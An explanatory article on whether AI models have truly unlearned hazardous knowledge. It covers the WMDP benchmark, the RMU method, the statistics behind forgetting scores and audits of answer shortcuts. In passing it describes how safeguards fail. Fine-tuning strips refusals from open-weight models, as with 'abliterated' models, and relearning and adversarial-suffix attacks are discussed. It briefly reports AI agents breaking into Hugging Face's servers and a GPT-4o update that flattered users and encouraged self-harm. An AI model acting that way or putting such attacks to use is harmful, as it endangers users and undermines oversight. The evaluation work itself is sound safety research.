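# Measuring whether AI models have unlearned hazardous knowledge, and using the result to decide on release

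## What it means to remove dangerous knowledge, and why the proof matters for release

Unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen body of knowledge. The idea comes from data protection, where researchers began looking in about 2016 for ways to remove one person's records from a model without retraining it from the start. Its use for safety is newer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which deals with pathogens, toxic chemicals and weaknesses in software. A developer who could remove this knowledge might be able to publish a capable model without helping people who want to build weapons.

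Developers and researchers usually support a claim of successful unlearning with a test score. They ask the model multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, often from the public Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), and report how far accuracy has fallen. The accuracy after unlearning is the forgetting score. Guessing among four choices gives 25%, so researchers read a score near 25% as a sign that the model has forgotten. How strongly the score supports that conclusion depends on what it means for a model to hold knowledge.

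### How a language model holds knowledge

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger of its two models. Given some text, a computer multiplies and adds using the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights so that these probabilities better fit real text. The model completes "the capital of France is" correctly because training has left weights that make "Paris" probable, not because anyone wrote that fact into it as a sentence.

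*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offers an influential account of where this happens. A feed-forward layer, one of the repeating building blocks of these models, computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, K and V are tables of weights, and f is a simple non-linear function. Each row of K acts as a key, and the better x matches it, the larger the resulting number. Each number then scales the corresponding row of V, and the layer outputs the sum of the scaled rows. A "memory" in this sense is a pattern to match, paired with an adjustment that makes certain outputs more likely. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) recounts how later researchers located individual facts in these layers and edited them.

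A model can hold the knowledge of a dangerous specialty without using a noticeable share of its capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a capacity of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, based on experiments with artificial sets of facts, while *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 3.6. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which *Physics of Language Models* estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris's team trained models no larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so these figures give only a rough scale for today's systems. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that storing the founding year of an institution takes about 9 bits. Ten thousand such facts would fill less than a thousandth of one percent of the 7-billion-parameter model. Li also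 found that larger models recall more obscure facts, so we should expect models to hold more dangerous material as they grow.

Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a model with a database, where an administrator can find a record and erase it. Nobody can do this cleanly with a model's weights. Methods for editing single facts exist, but they generalize unreliably and do not yet scale well. A model can also derive some dangerous information that was never stored as a fact. The paper points out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and that deleting all of high-school chemistry would be absurdly broad.

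### Refusal, unlearning and data filtering

Developers have three main ways of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's answers, and they differ in what happens to the knowledge itself.

Refusal training, which follows the main training run, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. This can make test scores misleadingly low. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on long-form biology questions. The released version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so the score gave no information about what the model knew. After further training that removed the refusals and also aimed to improve its biology, the model exceeded the human expert baseline on the same test. Refusals can also lower scores on harmless tests. Li found that they can hide tens of percentage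 points of ordinary factual knowledge in heavily safety-tuned models.

OpenAI has since moved away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards answers for being both safe and useful, so a request with both good and bad uses can get a partial reply. This training still controls the model's outputs and does not remove the knowledge.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Researchers begin with a forget set, the texts whose content they want gone, and a retain set, the texts on which the model should stay unchanged. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define success as the model neither retaining nor exhibiting anything from the forget set, with no harm to its unrelated abilities. *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit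 that led the creation of the question set, contrasts unlearning with refusal. Existing safeguards teach a model to withhold hazardous knowledge, while unlearning removes it "from the model altogether".

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data on the weights, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They say most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress, and offer no guarantee that the model could never produce the content. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, is an example. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as preserving the model's internal activity on retain text and pushing that activity in an unrelated direction on forget text. This scrambles the processing of dangerous material, but only further tests can show whether the material is gone from the weights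 or just harder to access.

Even real removal of hazardous knowledge might not be enough, because a model can sometimes rebuild an ability from harmless knowledge it kept. Barez and colleagues see this as a basic limit on using unlearning to control what models can do, and consider the method better suited to deleting identifiable personal data.

Data filtering happens before training. The developer leaves documents on the dangerous subject out of the training data, so the model never learns from them. Researchers often call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep the quotation marks because a model can generalize from the remaining documents to something close to what was left out. Filtering is also expensive to correct, since a developer who later finds a gap in the filter may have to repeat the training. Training gpt-oss-120b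 took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave their filtered models biological information.

A developer can combine these measures. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests. This is another reason a low score on a released model is hard to interpret without further tests.

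### Open and closed weights

Users of a closed-weight model such as Claude send their text to the company's servers and receive an answer, while the weights stay with the company. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. In an interview for CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, New York University cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared an open-weight model to a helper "you just get to take home".

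A developer of a closed model can filter questions and answers, check who its customers are, and watch for misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why these safeguards don't carry over to open-weight models. Users can trivially switch off a filter that runs outside the model, and no central operator sees what they do with it. The developer also can't recall the model. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. When OpenAI released that model, it acknowledged that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that the company could then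 neither add protections nor "revoke access".

Many people modify open-weight models. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models that someone has modified to stop them refusing requests. A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore has to be built into the weights and survive further training by strangers. Wallace and colleagues write that the "key flaw" of earlier release tests was that they covered only the version the developer published.

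How much tampering the removal of knowledge should withstand is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) will undo any safeguard, so developers can only aim to make the attempt burdensome. EleutherAI, which helped train the filtered models, concedes the same in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*. It claims that filtering makes models resistant to tampering and hopes this will be enough against attackers who are short of data, but it does not claim that filtering would withstand unlimited training on good data.

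Keeping weights closed also has drawbacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because the guardrails on advanced closed models had wrongly classified the work as an attack. In the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued in part that open models make it easier to find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign, and its head, Dario Amodei, thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Convincing proof of unlearning would matter a great deal to this dispute, because it would let a developer release the weights of a capable model without releasing the dangerous knowledge.

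### From a low score to a release decision

A structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use is a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), which adapts the practice to advanced AI, uses the term inability argument for the case that a model cannot cause the harm in question, even with its weights public and every restriction gone. That is the argument a developer makes by pointing to a forgetting score as grounds for release, and it needs five claims to hold:

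1. The score is low.
2. The model cannot produce the tested knowledge, however anyone asks for it.
3. Nobody can cheaply restore the knowledge to the weights, or supply it from outside.
4. The proxy questions, which cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind but safe to publish, stand for the truly hazardous knowledge.
5. Without that knowledge, the model gives an attacker no meaningful help.

The published templates have similar requirements. *Safety Cases* requires proxy tasks that the model fails even after developers have trained it to succeed at them, and reasons to think it will keep failing as people modify it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, treats proxy tasks as adequate only if a model's failure on them implies that the threat is of no concern.

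The score supports release only if all five claims are true. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each claim, given that the earlier ones are true, their confidence in all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is the confidence in safety that the score alone justifies. The probability that release is safe may be higher, because the model might be harmless for some other reason. A failed claim therefore does not prove the model dangerous. The developer may have a different argument for release, such as that attackers can already download something just as capable.

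Each kind of evidence on unlearning tests one or more of these claims. Audits of the questions show whether a low score reflects the right knowledge and whether the proxy is fair. Rewording the questions or asking for written answers shows whether the model can still access the knowledge. This is a form of elicitation, in which an evaluator tries to bring out the most a model can do. In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model a little further and measure how much knowledge comes back. Other researchers put the missing information into the prompt.

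The last claim concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, so evidence on it has to involve people. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs only an explanation of the recipe's finer points, or the details of a single innocuous reaction. A model could help that user even if it failed every question in a hazard benchmark.

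*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats inability arguments as a starting point that will stop working once developers' systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. If unlearning worked, developers could use these arguments for longer, because a model could be very capable in general but still incapable in one chosen field.

### Validity

Much of the trouble with these five claims concerns validity, which is whether a score measures what people think it measures and predicts what happens outside the test. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and distinguishes several aspects of it. Content validity is whether the tasks cover every important part of the subject. A biological weapons test made up entirely of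 virology questions would have poor content validity. Ecological and predictive validity concern how well the test reflects real settings and predicts future performance.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures describe language-model benchmarks in general, not hazard tests, and agreement was moderate where two people reviewed the same article. Even so, they suggest that validity can't be taken for granted in this field.

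According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. On an ordinary benchmark, this habit can lead people to credit a model with an ability it lacks. Unlearning tests carry the opposite risk of mistaking a low score for ignorance, which is arguably worse because so many other things can lower a score, including refusals, general damage to the model, and trouble with the answer format. Predicting real harm from these scores is harder still, because nobody can check them against a record of attacks that people carried out with unlearned models. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as controlled trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help.

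## How the multiple-choice forgetting score is made

Until 2024, most tests for hazardous knowledge in language models were private. AI companies and government institutes wrote them, and each covered only a few specific routes to harm. The Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and consultants built WMDP as a public alternative, at a cost of more than $200,000. They designed it to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to compare methods of removing it.

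### Writing questions that are safe to publish

A public test of weapons knowledge could teach people about weapons. To avoid this, the WMDP team sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest level is ordinary science that a model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria power the cell. The highest is knowledge that would directly help someone build a weapon. Every WMDP question comes from the middle level, which includes expert virology and analyzing software for weaknesses.

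The middle level holds the proxy questions, which the team chose for their relation to the top level. Some cover a precursor of hazardous knowledge. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones. Others cover closely related knowledge. In chemistry, the hazard varies widely within a single topic, so the team looked for questions close to the boundary of what is sensitive. In cybersecurity, many questions cover one component of an attack that needs several. The team expected a model that lost the knowledge in the middle level to lose much of the knowledge in the top level too.

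The writers, specialists in the three fields, started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, the steps run from choosing an agent, through a cycle of designing, building and testing, to release. In cybersecurity, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. In chemistry, they run from obtaining materials to deploying a weapon. The writers then asked what an attacker would need to know at each step. They favored offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety, would hurt legitimate users.

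The released set has 3,668 questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Coverage within each field is uneven. About 62% of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and turning them into attacks, and only 20 concern gathering information about a target. The team chose this emphasis because it considers finding and exploiting weaknesses the hardest stage for attackers and one where language models could help a great deal. It also left some gaps in biology deliberately, adding no further material on releasing pandemic agents because it judged the subject too sensitive. Any public benchmark will have this weakness, because its writers have the most reason to leave out the most dangerous parts of a threat model.

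At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team immediately dropped those. Most concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two additional experts reviewed each question in these fields for sensitive information. Finally, lawyers helped check the set against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of certain technical information.

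The Center for AI Safety announced 4,157 questions, but the version it and its partners published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 has 3,668. The published paper does not explain the reduction. The team also replaced its unlearning method between the two versions, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The results below come from the later version, except where another paper reports its own.

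### From a prompt to a percentage

The test is zero-shot, meaning the model sees no solved examples first. The prompt consists of a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a subject, then one question, four options labeled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model calculates a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The scoring program compares only the logits of the four letters and records the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer. Accuracy is the percentage of questions on which this letter is correct.

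Suppose a model gives a probability of 2% to A, 5% to B, 3% to C and 1% to D, and spreads the other 89% over words such as "I" and "The". The program records B, the most probable of the four letters. If the program had let the model generate text, the model would probably have started a sentence, which might have been a refusal, a correct explanation or nonsense.

Because the program reads only four letters, a model can't decline a question. This is an advantage over the written tests in which OpenAI's released gpt-oss scored 0.0 by refusing. But the program also records an answer from a model that can no longer make sense of the question. If unlearning leaves a model favoring the letter C whatever the question, it will score about 25% on a test whose correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, the same as a model without the knowledge would get by guessing. A model can also score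 above 25% without any hazardous knowledge if the options contain clues, such as a correct answer that is longer than the others.

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers, so the team used one fixed version of a common testing program, the lm-evaluation-harness, for every model it could download. The team tested GPT-4 by hand with the same prompt template.

A forgetting score also needs controls, because the easiest way to make a model fail a hazard test is to ruin the model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from another benchmark, made up of questions about fictional authors. After a crude form of unlearning, a model answered a question about one author's parents by repeating the word "always", and three standard measures of forgetting gave it a perfect result.

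The WMDP team used two controls. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, scored the same way as WMDP. MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns, with GPT-4 grading the replies. A successful method should lower WMDP accuracy to about 25% and leave the scores on both controls unchanged.

The team considers a model with a low score likely to lack the knowledge needed to help an attacker. It does not consider a model with a high score necessarily dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A developer who wants to release a model depends on the first inference, but the team warns that relying on WMDP alone may give "a false sense of model safety".

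### From CUT to RMU

The team's first unlearning method, CUT, changed a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next as the model processes text. When the text was hazardous, CUT pushed the activations in a direction meant to resemble how the model would represent the subject for a novice. Later experiments showed that this direction was unimportant and that CUT worked because it made the activations larger. The team replaced it with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes the activations in a random direction and performs just as well.

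The change affects how we interpret the score. The description of CUT suggests a model that has gone back to a beginner's understanding of biology, but RMU gets the same result by disrupting the model's processing, without aiming for a beginner's understanding.

RMU uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and training changes the other. The method picks a layer and compares the activations there, using two losses, which are numbers that training tries to make small:

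L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

M_updated(t) and M_frozen(t) are the activations of the two copies at token t, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, drawn once at the start, and c sets how far along it the target lies. Every token of hazardous text has the same target, c·u, so training moves the activations for very different passages toward one meaningless point. This makes it hard for later layers to process the text. On harmless text, the retain loss penalizes any departure from the original model's activations. The weight α sets the balance between the two losses.

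The team tried the method on three models that anyone could download: Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. It used the seventh layer, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr, and c = 300 for the other two. Training took at most 500 batches of text, a tiny amount compared with a language model's original training.

RMU changes weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. If later layers store facts as keys and values, as the previous section described, those facts may still be there, and a matching input could retrieve them. The team acknowledges that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They designed the method for companies that keep their weights closed and can apply it just before putting a model online. Their threat model excluded attackers who can retrain the model, as users of open-weight models can.

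The choice of texts also affects how to interpret the score. The biology forget set includes the scientific papers that the writers drew their questions from. RMU never trains the model on the questions themselves, so the test requires some generalization from the papers. But a low score is strongest as evidence about material close to those papers, and hazardous knowledge from other sources could have survived. For cybersecurity, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passages on offensive topics, had Mixtral rate each from 0 to 10, and kept those rated 9 or higher.

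The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of text from Wikipedia. The team had also assembled retain sets of general biology and general computing, but RMU worked better with retain texts that were clearly different from the forget set. Similar texts risked teaching the model the hazardous material again. The retain loss therefore did little to protect ordinary knowledge in related subjects.

### The 2024 results

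The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU, as the Center for AI Safety and its partners reported it in 2024. The last two columns are subjects within MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
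| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU removed most of each model's advantage over guessing on the hazard questions and lowered overall MMLU accuracy by at most two points. MT-Bench scores barely changed. Zephyr's fell the most, from 7.33 to 7.10.

RMU was a real advance over three older unlearning methods, which did much worse on Zephyr. LLMU lowered biology accuracy by only about four points, to 59.5%, while MMLU fell to 44.7% and the MT-Bench score fell to 1.00. SCRUB had the lowest biology score of the three, but it was still 43.8%, and its MT-Bench score was 1.43.

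Scores on the cybersecurity test had less room to fall. Even GPT-4 answered only 55.3% of its questions correctly, compared with 82.2% in biology, and Zephyr started just 19 points above chance. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because it doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities, and Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%. So even in the original paper, a good result on WMDP covered only biology and cybersecurity.

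The last two columns of the table show accuracy on neighboring subjects. Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. These questions test introductory virology, which the team wanted the model to keep, but after unlearning Zephyr did worse on them than on the hazardous biology questions. Its accuracy on computer security fell by 20 points. Accuracy fell much less in more distant subjects, from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology and from 50.0% to 49.0% in college computer science. MMLU averages over dozens of subjects, so the near-total loss of one hardly affects overall accuracy.

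The team found the same problem when it tried RMU on harmless subjects. After it made Zephyr unlearn law, accuracy on MMLU's international and professional law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy in jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning economics did less damage, lowering accuracy in econometrics by only about four points. RMU's precision seems to depend on how much a subject overlaps with related ones. The team thinks biology contains some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programs, that a model could lose without much harm to defenders. It is less optimistic about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use mostly the same knowledge.

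### How close 31.2% is to chance

The Center for AI Safety's announcement says unlearning reduced WMDP performance "to random chance", but the published paper says "near random". The difference matters, and we can calculate it for Zephyr's score of 31.2% in biology.

First, we need to correct for guessing. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Its accuracy a is then

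a = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

which we can rearrange into the chance-corrected score:

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

Before unlearning, Zephyr's corrected score was (0.637 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 51.6%. Afterwards it was (0.312 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 8.3%. This is equivalent to answering about 657 of the 1,273 questions without guessing before unlearning, and about 105 afterwards. By this measure, RMU removed 84% of the knowledge the test could detect, although raw accuracy fell by only about half.

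The assumption behind the correction is crude. A model that can rule out two wrong options and then guesses will get half of those questions right without knowing any of the answers. The 105 could therefore reflect only partial knowledge of a larger number of questions.

Next, we need to know how much luck could contribute. If a model guesses on n questions, the standard error of its accuracy, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

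√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

For 1,273 questions, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so a pure guesser would score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. Zephyr's 31.2% is about five standard errors above 25%, and a guesser would do that well less than once in a million attempts. The score is close to 25% but too high to be explained by guessing. The same is true of all six WMDP scores after RMU in the table. The closest, Zephyr's 28.2% in cybersecurity, is more than three standard errors above 25%.

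We can conclude from this calculation that something other than luck raised the score, but not what. The cause could be hazardous knowledge that RMU did not remove, or clues in the answer options that any model could use. The calculation also treats the questions as independent. If several come from the same scientific paper, a model may tend to get them all right or all wrong, and the true uncertainty is then larger than the calculated one.

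A score of exactly 25% would also leave some doubt. With 1,273 questions, a model whose true accuracy is about 27.4% could get that score, and such a model would know roughly 40 of the answers. WMDP counts every question equally, but an attacker might need only a few of the facts. For the 408 chemistry questions, the standard error rises to 2.1 points, so a larger share of known answers could go undetected.

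### Linear probes and the withheld questions

The team also used linear probes to look for knowledge that might not show up in the letter scores. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its output, so it might detect answers that the model still represents internally but no longer expresses. For each layer of the unlearned models, the researchers trained a probe to pick the correct answer on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, then tested it on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

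This makes it less likely that RMU changed only the last step, in which the model matches its answer to a letter. It doesn't show that the weights have lost the knowledge. A linear probe reads the activations that the model produces for a given question, and it can find only information that a weighted sum of those activations can separate. RMU trains the model to produce scrambled activations on these subjects. A probe would therefore miss facts that remain in later layers but that the model can't retrieve from scrambled activations.

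The researchers also tried an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a question so that the model answers it. The attack succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a specialized processor. The researchers describe the experiment as qualitative, and it covered only one question from each field, so I would count it as only a weak sign that RMU does more than teach refusal.

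The most important check was whether WMDP is a good proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. During its review, the team had removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information. It kept them as a private test and gave them to Zephyr before and after RMU. Both times, Zephyr's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, and the team concluded that WMDP is "a reasonable proxy".

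This is direct evidence for the fourth claim in the case for release, that the proxy questions represent the truly hazardous knowledge, and few benchmarks offer similar evidence. But the comparison covers only one small model and one field. With 122 questions, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a difference of several points between the private and public scores could go unnoticed. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones and had the same four-choice format. They show that forgetting extends slightly past the line between publishable and sensitive knowledge, but they can't show that it reaches the detailed practical knowledge at the top level, which the team never set out to write questions about.

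### The same test in 2026

Researchers still use WMDP to judge new methods. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls it a "specialized standard" for hazardous knowledge and proposes a refinement of RMU.

Researchers still use Zephyr-7B, too. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tested their method on it with WMDP's cybersecurity questions and used MMLU as the control, as the original team had done two years earlier. Accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47% on the cybersecurity questions and from 58.90% to 58.05% on MMLU. For RMU, they report 28.20% on the cybersecurity questions and 57.50% on MMLU.

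With 1,987 questions, 26.47% is only about one and a half standard errors above 25%, so it is compatible with guessing, whereas RMU's score is not. But the two methods differ by only 1.73 points, or about 34 questions. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, which is too large to establish that one method forgets more than the other. Comparing the results question by question could be more precise.

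Other recent work keeps the questions but changes the score. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) gave WMDP questions to Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B and counted how often their system refused to answer. With Qwen3-14B, it refused 96.0% of the biology questions and 3.3% of the MMLU questions. The refusal rate measures how well a filter recognizes a subject, so it is not comparable with a forgetting score, even though both are labeled WMDP. The models these two papers tested on WMDP have 7 to 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of gpt-oss-120b's size. The original team had already used larger models in 2024, including Yi-34B.

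The method that Turani and colleagues tested also shows that a low score is weak evidence of what the weights contain, because the method does not change them. A separate program compares each incoming question with a library of forbidden topics and, when it finds a match, rotates the model's activations away from the subject. The researchers state that the forgotten content stays in the weights, and that anyone with access to them can recover the original model. They intend the method only for models whose weights stay closed. Even so, its WMDP score of 26.47% is closer to chance than any the original team achieved by retraining.

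## What the questions measure: audits of the benchmark

People who interpret forgetting scores usually assume that a model without hazardous knowledge would get about 25% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues checked this for WMDP's biology questions and found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, gets 46% right. That is about 586 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 318 for blind guessing. A likely reason is that experts add qualifications to the correct answer to make it strictly true, and use fewer words for the wrong ones.

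A model's high score before unlearning might come partly from cues of this kind, and a lower score later might partly reflect the loss of those cues.

### Answering without the question

Researchers had already found that language models can do well on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks, including MMLU, the usual control in unlearning research. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than a baseline that always picks the letter that is most often correct. The largest gap was 33 percentage points, and larger models tended to do better.

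They then tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the tests. To check, they gave the models each question with four copies of the correct answer, with blank options, or with no options, so a model could find the right letter only by remembering the test item. The models beat the baseline only once, and by a small margin, so exact memorization explained little.

Another possibility was that some options look right on their own. Models did worse on MMLU and a school science test when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together. So on these tests the models were also comparing options, for example by picking the odd one out.

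Finally, the models might have worked out the missing question. The researchers asked the models to guess it from the options and then answer their own guess. The researchers then examined 43 cases from the science test in which one model chose the right answer this way and an option answered the guessed question. In 42% of these cases, the guess meant the same as the original question.

This last result makes choices-only accuracy harder to interpret, since someone who can reconstruct an expert question from its options probably knows something about the subject. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues for this reason that choices-only accuracy alone can't show that a benchmark is flawed. It also reports that models trained to reason step by step score higher without the question than earlier models did. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for auditing tests,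 therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options and their guess at the question doesn't match the real one.

### The robust and cloze subsets

O'Brien and colleagues applied the choices-only test to WMDP's biology questions with three models. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly. If their correct answers had been unrelated, we would expect about 180 shared questions, so the models were probably responding to the same features of the options.

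The researchers removed these 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. It only partly controls for questions that the options give away. Llama 3.3 had answered about 696 questions correctly from the options alone, so subtracting the 405 leaves about 291 in the subset. That is 34% of the 868, well above chance. The corresponding figures for the other two models are 29% and 27%. The subset may be weaker than these figures suggest, because the researchers used the same three models to decide what to remove, and a different model could find cues that these three missed.

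The robust subset may also leave out questions that test real knowledge. A biologist, for example, can reject an option that makes a false claim about a virus without seeing the question. The rule O'Brien and colleagues used to remove 405 questions doesn't check for this, unlike the one in *BenchMarker*. A developer who reports only the robust score could therefore understate what a model knows, which is more dangerous than overstating it when deciding on release.

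The second subset changes how the program scores the answers. In cloze scoring, the model sees the question without any options. The program then adds each of the four answers in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it. An answer *a* made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ gets the score

score(a) = (1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | question, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

and the program picks the answer with the highest score. Dividing by n corrects for length. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The first is more probable as a whole (0.04 against about 0.008) only because it is shorter. The averages favor the second.

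Some questions make no sense without their options, such as those that ask which of the following is the most effective, or that have "all of the above" as an answer. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these and removed them, leaving 1,076. They filtered the full set without first removing the 405 questions with shortcuts, so this subset can still contain some of those. Protection against shortcuts comes instead from the format, which prevents the model from comparing options. A model may still assign one answer a higher probability because it reads like a sentence from a textbook, whatever the question. A model that could give the right answer in other words may also assign a low probability to the benchmark's wording.

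The table shows the scores of one 6.9-billion-parameter model on each version. The researchers trained the model on unfiltered data and did not apply unlearning. The last column corrects for guessing, as with Zephyr's scores, by treating 25% as zero.

| Version | Questions | Accuracy | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1,273 | 52.8% | 37% |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.2% | 24% |
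| Cloze subset | 1,076 | 36.3% | 15% |

The estimate of the model's knowledge more than halves between the first row and the last, although its weights were the same each time. The model correctly answered 73.3% of the 405 questions that the researchers removed to make the robust subset. Models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained without most of the relevant documents still answered roughly half of those questions correctly, which is hard to explain unless the questions contain cues to the answers.

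The stricter versions leave less room to measure a fall, since this model's cloze score starts only 11 points above chance. An unlearning method could reach 25% on the cloze subset after removing much less knowledge than it would need to on the full set.

The researchers also tested whether unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests could explain a low score. They trained two models, one filtered and one unfiltered, on about 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their filter flagged. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them hardly changed. Familiarity with the format therefore explains little of the difference between these two models. The question remains open for unlearned models, because the unlearning method itself may have damaged their ability to handle questions on the subject.

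### Where zero lies

Papers on unlearning still mostly use plain accuracy with 25% as the zero point. Li and colleagues give 25% as the chance level for the biology questions, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats lower accuracy on WMDP as a stronger unlearning effect. To see how much depends on the zero point, we can replace the 25% in the correction for guessing with an adjustable guesser's score g:

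k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

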